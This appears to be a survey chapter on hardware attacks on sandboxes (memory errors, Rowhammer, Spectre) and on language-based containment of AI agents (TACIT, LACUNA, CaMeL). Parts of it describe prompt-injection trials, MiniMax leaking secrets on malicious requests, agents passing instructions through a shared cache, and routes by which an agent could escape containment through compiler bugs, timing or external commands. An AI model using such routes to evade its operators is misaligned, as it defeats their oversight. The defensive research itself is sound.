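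Green is more broadly concerned that agents can communicate when operators believe they have separated them. In a passage Willison quotes, Green explains that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed the recipients' behavior. He compares this to a computer worm and argues that personal agents connected by email or shared documents would have everything a worm needs. Even if every sandbox blocked all forbidden destinations, the instructions would still spread, because the agents were allowed to use the cache.

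## Experiments with hardware faults and speculative execution

Compilers, runtimes and kernels depend on the hardware. A soundness proof, for example, assumes that a program reading a memory cell gets back the value it last wrote there, but real memory occasionally returns a different value.

Suppose a variable in a Java program refers to a `Photo` object. Before the program started, the bytecode verifier established that the variable could hold only a `Photo`, so the virtual machine follows the reference without checking it again. If one bit of the stored address changes, the reference may lead to an `Account` object instead, and the program will read and write the account's fields as if they belonged to a photo. Java checks some conversions at run time, which stopped Amin and Tate's program, but it doesn't make this check when a program reads an ordinary field.

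### Memory errors in two Java virtual machines

In *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (2003), Govindavajhala and Appel measured how much an attacker could gain from a memory error. They wrote a Java program that passes the verifier and does nothing forbidden as long as the memory works. It fills as much memory as it can and waits for a bit to flip. If the flip is useful, the program obtains two references of incompatible types to the same object. It can then read or write any address in the process, run its own machine code, or alter the Security Manager that enforces Java's sandbox.

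The program was tested on two commercial virtual machines, IBM's and Sun's. In the first experiment, software inside IBM's virtual machine flipped bits in the process's memory. The program could exploit a flip in any of 26 of the 32 bits in each of its references, and these bits made up about 70% of the process's data space.

In the second experiment, a separate process flipped one random bit in the computer's 128 megabytes of physical memory, which the operating system and other programs also used.

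| | IBM | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 3,032 | 292 |
| Program detected the changed bit | 1,353 | 154 |
| Program took control | 998 | 112 |
| Success rate | 33% | 38% |
| Predicted success rate | 32% | 34% |

The rates are lower than 70% mainly because about half of the errors fell outside the program's data.

Govindavajhala and Appel cite an earlier study, which found that a random error in the code of `ssh`, an ordinary remote-login program, would compromise it about 0.1% of the time. The big difference in their own experiment is that the attacker wrote the program that was running when the error occurred.

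### The chance of success before a crash

Some errors crash the virtual machine or the operating system, which ends the attack. Let p be the probability that an error gives the attacker control and q the probability that it causes a crash. With the remaining probability, 1 − p − q, nothing important happens and the attacker waits for another error. The chance of eventually succeeding is therefore

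> p + (1 − p − q)p + (1 − p − q)²p + … = p/(p + q).

In the IBM trials, p was 998/3,032, or about 0.33. The crashes consisted of 355 errors that the program detected but couldn't exploit, 23 failures of the operating system and up to 22 other failures of the virtual machine. That makes q about 400/3,032, or 0.13, and p/(p + q) is 998/1,398, or 71.4%. (It is a coincidence that this is close to the 70% in the first experiment, which is a share of bits.)

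The program could also ignore any error that it couldn't identify as safe to use. Only 45 of the 3,032 errors would then have caused a crash, and the chance of eventual success would have risen to 93.7%. The attacker has to wait longer, though, because the program also ignores some errors that would have worked.

Govindavajhala and Appel then caused real errors by opening a desktop computer and heating its memory chips with a 50-watt spotlight about two centimetres away. Isolated errors began to appear between 80 and 100 °C, and a successful attack took about a minute. The attack worked on both virtual machines. In about 15 attempts on IBM's, the success rate was roughly the predicted 71%.

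The heat was hard to control, and too many errors at once could corrupt the operating system on the disk so badly that it needed reinstalling, so the researchers started the computer from a CD. A real attacker would have to get the temperature right the first time, and probably without opening the case. Smart cards and similar devices were more plausible targets, because their holders can heat them but aren't supposed to control what runs inside.

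An attacker with no physical access could wait for a natural error, such as one caused by a cosmic ray. The researchers estimated that this would take several months on one desktop computer, so the attacker would need to get the program onto many machines.

### Defences against memory errors

Govindavajhala and Appel recommended error-correcting code (ECC) memory as the main defence. It typically stores 8 extra bits with every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. They estimated that it would add about 3% to the price of a personal computer, and thought most manufacturers left it out because of low profit margins.

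"Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine" argues that error checks have to cover the whole path between the memory and the processor, including caches and connecting wires, because the attack works wherever the error occurs. The system should also record every error, even those it corrects, and shut down or at least stop untrusted programs if several occur in a short time. A strong defence also needs more check bits, because three wrong bits in one word can get past the usual code.

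If errors are rare and random, a three-bit error is extremely unlikely to occur before the system has noticed several smaller ones. But Govindavajhala and Appel warned that engineers had designed ECC for natural faults, not a coordinated attack. Their attacker could only wait for memory errors or induce them with heat. About a decade later, researchers found that a program could cause the errors itself.

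### Rowhammer from JavaScript

Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the computer must refresh every row, at least once every 64 milliseconds in DDR3 and DDR4 memory. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the cells in neighbouring rows. If a program opens the same rows often enough between refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose so much charge that its bit changes. In this effect, called Rowhammer, the program never accesses the cell that changes, which may belong to another process or to the kernel.

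*Rowhammer.js* (Gruss, Maurice and Mangard, 2015) describes earlier work in which Kim and colleagues found that 85% of the DDR3 modules they examined were vulnerable to Rowhammer. Seaborn then used Rowhammer to gain full privileges on Linux and to escape from Google's Native Client. In the escape, a flipped bit changed what a harmless instruction did after Native Client's verifier had approved it.

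Programs normally get recently used data from the processor's cache, without reaching the DRAM. Seaborn's attack used a special instruction that removes data from the cache, and Google responded by banning that instruction in Native Client. JavaScript has no such instruction, but Gruss and colleagues showed that ordinary reads could also push data out of the cache quickly enough to cause bit flips, which they did from a web page in Firefox and Chrome. Some of their test machines were vulnerable with default settings, others only when the researchers made the memory refresh less often.

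Babcock and colleagues cite this demonstration for the hardware loophole. Gruss and colleagues focused on causing the errors from JavaScript and relied on Seaborn's work for turning them into control of the machine.

The demonstration applies better to an AI that writes programs than to the case Babcock and colleagues had in mind, in which the AI is itself the contained program. Gruss and colleagues could choose every memory access, but an AI whose developers wrote its code would have to produce the right accesses through its inputs and calculations. That may be possible in some programs, since a later attack called Nethammer caused the necessary accesses through a computer's network card, but it is much harder than writing a suitable loop.

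Memory manufacturers responded with Target Row Refresh, in which the memory chip looks for rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes the rows next to them early. This didn't stop attacks from JavaScript. In 2021, *SMASH* demonstrated one that took an average of 15 minutes to compromise Firefox on computers with DDR4 memory.

Earlier browser attacks had been tested on very few memory modules, so De Ridder, Jattke and Razavi (2025), in *Posthammer*, tested 28 DDR4 modules from the three major manufacturers to see how common such vulnerabilities were. The method from *SMASH* worked on 8 modules, and a later method, SledgeHammer, worked on 2. The *Posthammer* method caused bit flips on 24 modules when run as native code and on 17 when run as JavaScript.

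They also built a complete attack on Firefox that let a script read and write memory throughout the process that displays web pages. Finding suitable bit flips took an average of about 7 minutes on one especially vulnerable memory module and 11 minutes on another. The attack completely defeated JavaScript's memory safety, but the browser's process sandbox still restricted what the script could do to the rest of the computer. The JavaScript tests used only one older generation of Intel processor, and the attack filled a large part of the machine's memory. Limiting a program to a few megabytes of memory and a few seconds of running time would block this version of the attack, though perhaps not a better one.

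### DDR5 memory and graphics processors

DDR5, the current generation, at first seemed much more resistant. *TFL* (2026), a paper on using bit flips to attack language models, recounts that the first successful attack on DDR5 worked on only 1 of 10 modules. Better defences in the memory and its controller made it harder to open a row often enough to flip bits, though the cells were no sturdier than before.

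In *Phoenix*, Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026) worked out how those defences select which rows to refresh, then caused bit flips on all 15 DDR5 modules they tested. Their exploit gained full control of a computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. All the modules came from SK hynix, and Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* reports that the researchers used only one type of AMD processor, so the result doesn't show that every DDR5 system is vulnerable. De Ridder and colleagues had not yet found a way to attack newer DDR5 modules from JavaScript.

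The error correction built into DDR5 chips didn't prevent these attacks. According to *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, Google's account of its part in the research, current error-correcting schemes can't reliably detect such errors because they weren't designed for security. Google also considers memory encryption of little use here unless the system can detect altered data.

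Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large AI models, have separate memory with the same weakness. The first GPU attacks caused only about 16 bit flips per gigabyte on an Nvidia A6000. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused about 114,000 per gigabyte on the A6000 and 378,000 on an A5000, with error correction turned off.

Nvidia had recommended turning it on as the main defence. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues showed that this isn't enough:

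- Two wrong bits in the same word are too many to correct. They occurred about once an hour and crashed the GPU, which can take a cloud provider up to 20 minutes to restore.
- The GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects such an error, and an attacker's program can use the corrupted data in that time.
- Three wrong bits can mislead the error correction into "repairing" the data incorrectly, without reporting a problem.

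They used these weaknesses to gain higher privileges while error correction was on. The errors were neither rare nor random, which is the case Govindavajhala and Appel warned about in 2003. The attacker must be able to run native GPU code, so an operator can prevent the attack by denying untrusted programs access to the GPU, unless those programs have to train or run a large model.

### What memory makers can do about Rowhammer

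A newer defence, per-row activation counting, counts each row's activations and refreshes the neighbouring rows when the count gets too high. Older methods track only a few rows at a time, so attackers can evade them with decoy rows. Meyer and colleagues consider a defence of this kind mandatory for future memory. Google wrote that current DDR5 systems didn't support per-row counting, and *Rowhammer* (Cojocar and Leong, July 2026) described it as an optional part of the DDR5 standard. Cojocar and Leong, who work at Intel, recommend several layers of protection and doubt that anyone will solve the problem completely.

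Counting also slows programs down. *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* (2024) estimates a slowdown of less than 13% for ordinary programs on today's chips, but up to 94% on future chips whose cells are more easily disturbed. *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* (Antipov, October 2026) reports that AMD slowed down DDR5 memory to protect against Rowhammer, and that users noticed the effects although there had been no real attacks.

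The defences protect the contents of memory from changes, but they can also leak information, because a program can measure the delay when the memory stops to refresh a row. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) uses the delays caused by activation counting to recover secret encryption keys from a vulnerable program, and proposes a version of the defence with fixed timing. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses* (2025) uses similar delays to work out which websites someone is visiting.

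### Speculative execution

A program can also learn secrets from a computer whose memory works correctly. When a processor reaches a decision that depends on data it hasn't received yet, it tries to save time by guessing the outcome and continuing, which is called speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the correct path. But data that it read by mistake may have changed the cache, and the processor doesn't undo that change.

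When a program tries to read element 7 of a three-element array, the bounds check fails, as the language requires. But if the same check has succeeded many times before, the processor may predict that it will succeed again and read the memory beyond the array. The program never receives that value, but it can measure which later reads have become faster and, in some cases, work out the value from this.

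*Spectre Attacks* (2018) introduced a class of attacks that exploit speculative execution and showed that they could read arbitrary memory from a victim's process. The affected processors, from Intel, AMD and ARM, were in billions of devices.

### Why a language cannot keep secrets within one address space

In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) examined what speculative-execution attacks meant for programming languages. They worked at Google on its V8 engine, which they had both attacked and defended.

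Their explanation describes a computer's state in two ways. σ is the state that programmers know about, such as the values in memory, and µ is the processor's complete internal state, including its caches and predictions. A processor is correct if the µ it reaches always corresponds to the right σ. Many values of µ correspond to the same σ, and when the processor discards the work it did on a wrong prediction, it restores σ but not µ. The time a program takes depends on µ, so a program with a clock can learn things that σ doesn't contain. Type soundness and noninterference proofs usually describe only σ. This is why Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues' proof that code learns nothing about memory it can't reach holds only for a model without a clock.

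Mcilroy and colleagues conclude that in most languages with a timer, on most processors of the time, somebody can write a correctly typed function of this form:

```
read(address, bit) → bit
```

A universal read gadget is a function that returns any chosen bit of its process's memory. Working examples have been built in JavaScript and WebAssembly. Writing one requires detailed knowledge of the processor and the language's implementation, and the function may need long preparation and many attempts.

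Few languages avoid the problem, because the vulnerable features are common. They include bounds checks, objects with different layouts, functions called through variables, `switch` statements and the main loop of an interpreter. Interpreting a program instead of compiling it is therefore not a reliable defence.

The researchers considered three remedies in software:

- Browsers can make clocks less precise or remove them. But programs can build their own clocks from memory that several threads share, and can repeat an operation until even a coarse clock shows the difference.
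- A compiler can insert instructions that make the processor wait before each risky operation, which can make programs run orders of magnitude slower.
- A compiler can make a wrong guess harmless. For an array of length L, it can replace the index i with i × [i < L], where the bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. A guess that ignores the bounds check then reads element 0, which the program may read anyway.

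The team proved that a method of the last kind was correct in their model, but only against attacks that bypass a program's own checks. Other attacks exploit the processor's guesses about where a jump will lead or whether two operations use the same address. The team knew of no comprehensive software remedy, and wrote that these vulnerabilities "defeat all language-enforced confidentiality".

That conclusion depends on the program having some kind of timer. A pure Haskell function can't read a clock, and neither can a WebAssembly module whose host gives it no clock function or shared memory. Such a program couldn't read the results itself, but it might still pass them to an accomplice who can measure how long it takes to answer, like the function that reveals a PIN by repeating a pointless calculation.

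Researchers can also include speculation in the model. *SPECTECTOR* (2018) defines speculative non-interference, which requires that if an attacker can't tell two sets of secrets apart without speculation, they can't tell them apart with it either. Its tool tries to prove this for a given program. The proof depends on how well the model describes the processor, and manufacturers keep many of the details private.

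### How browsers responded

In January 2018, the major browsers made their clocks less precise and temporarily disabled shared memory, which scripts could use to build more precise clocks. Chrome's developers then stopped relying on JavaScript's restrictions to keep data secret. Mcilroy and colleagues report that they "shifted the security model" to process isolation, which places pages from different websites in different processes. A script may still read everything in its own process, but that process no longer contains another site's passwords. Chrome introduced this for most desktop users in 2018, and Firefox followed in 2021.

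Process isolation also depends on the processor. One variant of the attack let programs read kernel memory, because some processors checked permissions too late. Another let one process influence the processor's predictions for a different process, until Intel changed how its chips shared predictions. Separate processes could not give much protection until makers of processors and operating systems fixed these problems.

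Spectre also affects isolates that share a process, such as Cloudflare's. Even if V8 works as intended, one customer's data may leak to another unless the operator restricts clocks or moves suspicious programs to separate processes.

### Changing memory and reading it

Speculative attacks only read data, because the processor discards every forbidden result. A program therefore can't use speculation to overwrite a return address or call a function it doesn't have access to. In Joe-E, learning the address of a network object doesn't help a program use that object unless the program can also exploit a memory error. But a stolen password or access key can be useful immediately.

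Rowhammer and the 2003 attack change memory, so they can remove every restriction that the language imposes. They also need more particular conditions.

| Attack | What the attacker gains | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2003 | Control of the Java virtual machine | Physical access to the memory chips |
| Natural errors, 2003 | Control of the Java virtual machine | A Java program on many machines, and months of waiting |
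| Rowhammer in JavaScript, 2025 | Reading and writing the browser process's memory | A visit to a web page, and a vulnerable DDR4 module |
| Rowhammer on DDR5, 2026 | Full control of the computer | A program already running on a vulnerable system |
| Rowhammer on GPUs, 2026 | Higher privileges, or a crashed GPU | Permission to run native GPU code |
| Spectre in JavaScript or WebAssembly, 2019 | Reading the process's memory | A timer, and secrets in the same process |

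An attacker with physical access has more options. *Thunderhammer* (2025), for example, describes Rowhammer attacks from devices connected to a computer's expansion slot or Thunderbolt port. An operator who runs untrusted programs in a locked data centre can mostly ignore these attacks and the spotlight attack.

The operator needs different defences for the remaining attacks. Running the untrusted program in a separate process protects secrets from Spectre but doesn't reliably stop Rowhammer, because neighbouring rows of memory can belong to different processes. Error correction makes Rowhammer harder but has no effect on speculative reads. Giving the program its own computer, with no secrets on it, protects other programs' memory from both attacks. If the program takes over that computer, a firewall on another machine can still keep it off the network.

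## Trials in which AI agents write code in a restricted language

Several groups have tested language restrictions on programs that AI agents write. The most detailed trials come from EPFL, a Swiss university whose researchers develop the Scala language. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types). Agents normally act by calling tools one at a time. Under TACIT, an agent instead submits Scala code, which runs only after the compiler has accepted all of it.

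Their main example is a coding agent that works in a folder containing passwords and access keys. The agent's model runs on another company's servers, so anything the agent reads goes to that company. The folder may also contain text that an attacker wrote to give the model new instructions (prompt injection). An operating-system sandbox is little help because the agent has good reasons both to read the folder and to contact its model, and the leak occurs when data passes from one permitted action to the other. Wang and Zheng, who built the Sandlock sandbox, likewise concede that confining a single process can't solve this problem.

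### How Scala's types keep a secret

Scala's capture checking records in a value's type which capabilities the value can use. A function that takes text and writes it to the file `out` has the type `String ->{out} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns nothing useful. The braces list the capabilities the function can use, called its capture set. A function of type `String -> Unit` has an empty capture set, so it is pure and can't write to a file, contact a server or print.

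TACIT puts the content of secret files in a container called `Classified`. Code can work on the content only through methods such as this one:

```scala
def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`map` applies the function `op` to the secret and puts the result in a new container. The plain arrow means that `op` must be pure. An agent might submit the following:

```scala
requestFileSystem(".") {
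  val out = access("notes.txt")
  val key = readClassified("secrets/key.txt")

  key.map(s => s.trim)         // accepted
  key.map(s => out.write(s))   // rejected
}
```

The first function removes spaces from the key and uses only its argument. Its type is `String -> String`, so the compiler accepts it. The second function uses `out`, so the compiler gives it the type `String ->{out} Unit`. A function with capture set A can replace one with capture set B only if A ⊆ B, and {out} is not a subset of the empty set. The compiler reports that `out` "cannot flow into capture set {}" and rejects the whole submission, including the harmless line.

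If an agent prints a `Classified` value, its model receives only the text `Classified(****)`, while the user's screen shows the content. To summarise a secret document, the agent can pass it to a second model that the operator trusts, and the summary comes back as another `Classified` value. The types also stop code from keeping a capability after its block ends. The agent can't return a function that still uses `out` from the block above, because the function's type would include a capability that doesn't exist outside the block.

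The published library lets an agent's code connect to the network through a function called `requestNetwork`, and the code itself specifies which hosts to contact. The types prevent the code from sending classified data, but it can send ordinary data to any host the library accepts. An operator who wanted to block all connections would have to remove the function from the library.

### Safe mode and the trusted components

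Full Scala includes features that let a program hide the capabilities it uses, for example by converting a value to a type that doesn't mention them. TACIT's design therefore requires agents to write in safe mode, a subset of the language that forbids:

- type casts and pattern matches that the compiler can't check;
- features from Scala's `caps.unsafe` module;
- `@unchecked` annotations, which turn off particular checks;
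- reflection at run time;
- global objects and functions that aren't themselves safe.

Safe mode also turns on capture checking and, in TACIT, explicit nulls, which stop a program from using `null` where a type doesn't allow it. That should make it harder to repeat the trick Amin and Tate used against Scala in 2016.

Library authors can exempt their own code by marking it `@assumeSafe`, but they must then verify it themselves, as with `Trustworthy` modules in Safe Haskell. Scala's reference page *Safe Mode* gives the example of a function that asks the user for confirmation before it sends an email. The function uses an unrestricted mailer internally, but an agent can reach the mailer only through this function. According to the same page, safe mode doesn't track exceptions because almost any operation can cause one, so the host has to catch them and turn them into ordinary values, which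 it can then classify.

Odersky and colleagues assume that the agent's model may be working with an attacker, so they distrust all the code it writes and everything it reads. They trust the Scala compiler, the Java Virtual Machine that runs the compiled code, TACIT's library, and the second model. The reusable part of the library is about 1,000 lines long, but the compiler and the virtual machine are far larger.

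The second model's `chat` function needs no capability, so the compiler treats a call to it as pure, even though the call may send a request to a server. The operator chooses the server's address in a settings file. If that address belonged to an outside company, secrets would go there and the compiler would not prevent it.

At first TACIT didn't use the compiler's safe mode either. In March 2026, lampepfl's *TACIT*, the README from EPFL's Scala laboratory, said that a separate validator searched each submission for forbidden patterns and that the developers planned to switch to the official safe mode. Developers who add a database function to the library must also add patterns such as `java.sql` to the validator's list, or agents might bypass the new function. vm2 and the early versions of SES used similar lists, and their developers kept finding omissions. The README reports the same results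 as the paper's main safety trials, so those trials probably used the validator.

### Leaks with the types on and off

For the main safety trials, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a sample project with secret keys, a database and confidential documents. The researchers wrote 12 ordinary tasks, such as summarising an incident report, and combined each with 10 prompt injections. They also wrote 11 malicious requests with no injection. Five of these asked for secrets directly, and six used a false story, such as an administrator who urgently needed to replace passwords. They ran the resulting 131 trials on each model in two modes, one with secrets in `Classified` containers and one with secrets in plain text.

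| Trials in which a secret appeared in the agent's output | Types on | Types off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 120 with injections | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5, 120 with injections | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5, 11 malicious requests | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, share of all trials without a leak | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, share of all trials without a leak | 100% | 91.6% |

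Odersky and colleagues write that the type system blocked every injection and malicious request, but their comparison supports a weaker claim. Claude leaked nothing in its 120 injection trials even without the types, so those trials can't show that the types made it safer. Across both models, the types are associated with a different outcome in only 13 of 262 pairs of trials. In eight of those 13, MiniMax did what a malicious user asked when the types were off. That result is still useful, because the types protected the secrets from a model that follows requests to reveal them.

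Zero leaks in 131 trials is also consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 2.3% for attacks of the same kind. The compiler's rules are a stronger reason to expect such attacks to fail every time, provided the compiler applies them correctly.

The researchers then adapted the four standard sets of tasks from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark that covers banking, office work, Slack messages and travel. They ran about 950 attack trials with each of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high. One attack succeeded, in a trial where a user asked o4-mini-high to book a hotel and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted text, which AgentDojo counts as a success for the attacker. Odersky and colleagues point out that the rules allowed the agent to show public reviews to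 the user.

In this version, functions that read emails, files or reviews return classified text, so the injected instructions never reach the agent's model. They do reach the second model, but it can only reply with more text. The purity rule seems to have mattered less, since the functions for sending money and email declare no capabilities, and the agents had instructions to keep exploratory functions pure "when possible" and to choose carefully where to put actions with side effects. An injected document might therefore still influence an amount or address that the agent's code extracts from it.

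### Performance on ordinary tasks

Scala's capture checking is new, so models have seen few examples of it, which could make it hard for agents to use. Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. All three models they tested did slightly better with Scala, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. They attribute the improvement to the structured results and the compiler's error messages. The compiler rejected at most 7.93% of submissions in any group, and agents usually corrected these within one or two attempts.

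On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% through TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five problems. In the safety trials, agents completed more of their ordinary tasks with the types on. Claude's completion rate rose from 83.3% to 99.2%, perhaps because without the types it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection or ran out of time.

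### LACUNA

Most of the same group later built a more ambitious system, in which an agent's code becomes part of the running program. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets a programmer write `agent[Int]("...")` wherever the program needs an integer. When execution reaches that point, a model writes code for the task. The compiler checks the code against the required type and the variables available there, and the code runs only if every part passes. The new code can call `agent` again, so a model can divide a task into smaller ones.

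Suppose a program has a balance of 100 and asks the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance. The model writes code that subtracts correctly but returns a sentence instead of a number. LACUNA rejects the whole answer, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again. If a Python program executed the same text directly, it would subtract the money before anyone noticed the mistake.

Zhao and colleagues wrote roughly 400 tests, each combining a host program with a piece of code that the compiler should either accept or reject. All the tests passed. The faulty examples contain mistakes that agents commonly make, so the tests show that the system works as designed, but they weren't written to find code that a clever attacker could get past the compiler.

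LACUNA was less successful than TACIT against AgentDojo's attacks. Eight injections succeeded in about 1,900 trials, seven of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhao and colleagues explain that the types limit an agent to the capabilities it was given, but an attacker may get the model to misuse one of these. For instance, an agent that is allowed to send email could send the attacker's message. The operator has to decide which capabilities each task needs, and the compiler can't check whether the operator granted too many.

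The effect on ordinary work was also larger. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of tasks through LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That 14-point gap is substantial, although Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 29.1% through LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls. The compiler rejected 89% of the code this model wrote for telephone-company tasks, so the model made no progress on most turns. Rejected code does no harm, but an operator under pressure to get work done may be tempted to loosen the rules.

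### CaMeL and tracking data at run time

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks data instead of code. One model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts information from untrusted text. A custom interpreter runs the plan, labels each value with its origin, and checks these labels against a policy before every tool call. For example, the policy can block an email to an address that came from an untrusted web page.

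CaMeL's numbers in the table below come from its own developers. The other two groups ran the same attacks on their systems. The first four rows give the share of tasks that agents using o4-mini-high completed.

| | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% | 66.0% |
| Office work | 81.4% | 52.9% | 55.5% |
| Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
| Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
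| Successful injections, o4-mini-high | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Successful injections, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task performance as comparable to CaMeL's, but with o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed far more of the office and Slack tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, their results were mostly close, but TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL only 1.4%.

Odersky and colleagues argue that CaMeL's labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text, whereas TACIT never shows secret values to the agent's model. CaMeL's plans also can't define their own functions. Lifting that restriction while still checking programs in advance would require an analysis that can take exponential time. TACIT avoids this analysis because each function's type already lists what the function can use.

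*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of a Python subset, which inherits dynamic types, reflection and the use of exceptions to control a program's path. These features make it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that always end.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) goes further and defines a small language for writing agents, with information-flow guarantees proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The theorems are about the interpreter that calls the model, so they cover every agent written in the language. Like Moon and Varshney's verified framework, the paper doesn't try to prove anything about the model. Its proofs also don't cover the machine that runs the interpreter.

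### Python interpreters for model-written code

Models write Python more readily than Scala, so several developers have tried to make Python safe enough for agents. Some filter programs and then run them in the standard interpreter. *EffGen* (2026), a system for agents that use small models, removes Python's built-in functions from a program's environment and limits its time and memory. *EffGen* acknowledges that a determined attacker still has ways to try to reach forbidden modules, and recommends running the interpreter inside a Docker container for maximum security.

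*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes a stricter filter for an agent that answers questions about medicines. The filter rejects programs that contain `while` loops, classes or several other constructs, and allows only selected built-in functions. A proxy also blocks the attributes that Python programs can use to get from one object to the rest of the host process. The filter rejected fewer than 1% of the agent's programs, and the system falls back on an ordinary search when a program is rejected.

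That low rate shows that the restrictions rarely got in the way, but the trial didn't test whether they would contain a hostile program, since the agent was trying to look up medicines. The proxy resembles the one in pysandbox. DrugClaw's much smaller language removes many of the routes between objects that defeated pysandbox, but it still relies on an interpreter written in C.

Pydantic, a company that makes Python tools, wrote a new Python interpreter, Monty, in Rust. According to Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, Monty contains no C code and lets programs access files, settings and the network only through functions that the host supplies. This is closer to WebAssembly's imports than to pysandbox, because Monty's developers decide which parts of Python to add and don't have to find everything they should remove.

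Monty is meant to run inside the operator's process. According to Pydantic's *Monty* documentation, starting a sandbox and running an agent's code takes 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 200 for a WebAssembly engine and 900 for Docker. The trade-off for this speed is that a memory error or a mistake in a host function would expose everything in the operator's process. Pydantic labels the interpreter experimental and "not ready for prime time", but also offers a commercial version.

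Operators could add a second barrier by running the Monty interpreter in WebAssembly, though this would make it somewhat slower. Willison describes compiling Monty to WebAssembly in February 2026 in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*. A program that corrupted Monty's memory would then still have to escape from the WebAssembly module.

### Attacks on the compiler and runtime

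The injections in the EPFL trials tried to mislead the model. Attackers hid instructions in code comments, imitated system messages, invented errors that the agent could supposedly fix only with a password, or claimed that the secrets were test data. The most technical injections supplied Scala code that read secret files, which is ordinary code that the compiler is designed to reject. None of the attacks that Odersky and colleagues describe tried to find a program that the compiler wrongly accepts or to exploit a bug in the Java Virtual Machine.

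A more capable adversary would have good reason to look there, because a single flaw could leave every secret unprotected. Researchers have published computer-checked soundness proofs for the core of capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that a further proof is needed to show that safe mode provides its intended guarantees. Amin and Tate's work on Java showed that a full language can be unsound even when its core has been proved sound.

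Capture checking has already had a relevant bug. In the forum thread *Capture leak when using varargs?*, a user posted a program that the compiler wrongly accepted. A reply explained that the compiler would even have let the user declare the function pure, a mistake that would let code leak a `Classified` value. Odersky submitted a fix. The user later saw the same behaviour in newer versions, though another reply suggested that the user might not have switched on capture checking.

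Safe mode is newer still. Mazur's *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!* introduced it as an experimental feature, and *github scala/scala3 3.8.4-RC1* already lists fixes to its checks. It isn't among the features that became stable in the long-term support version announced in Mazur's *Scala 3.9 LTS released!*. Frequent fixes are normal for a young feature, and they show that people are finding problems. But AI agents have already found many soundness bugs in established Rust packages, and an agent with similar ability could search the Scala compiler for one it could use.

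If such an agent got past the compiler, little inside the process would stop it. TACIT's library uses Java's ordinary functions to access files, open connections and run other programs, and recent versions of Java no longer have a Security Manager to restrict them. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that, without safe mode, LACUNA leaves reflection and direct calls to other programs available, and the operator has to treat an agent's code like any other untrusted code.

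Some leaks wouldn't require a bug. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantee, so an agent could still learn a secret bit by bit from how long a pure function takes to run. External commands are a bigger gap, since Scala's types don't restrict another program once it has started. The agent requests these commands in its own code. In one example in the library's documentation, the code requests permission to run Python, which could then do anything the operating system allows. The researchers advise operators to permit only specific, safe commands.

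The README advises operators to disable the agent's built-in functions for files, web access and shell commands, since an agent that still has them can use them to bypass TACIT entirely. This advice is a practical example of Moon and Varshney's requirement of effect exclusivity.

For security-critical systems, Odersky and colleagues recommend adding an operating-system sandbox to catch escapes from the runtime. VirtusLab, a company that works on the compiler, says in *safe scala an introduction* that an accepted program "is guaranteed to execute safely", but also suggests combining language restrictions with other isolation. If TACIT's Scala code ran in a process without network access and the agent ran outside it, a program that got past the compiler's checks couldn't open a connection. It could still print a secret as ordinary output, and the agent would pass that output to its model.
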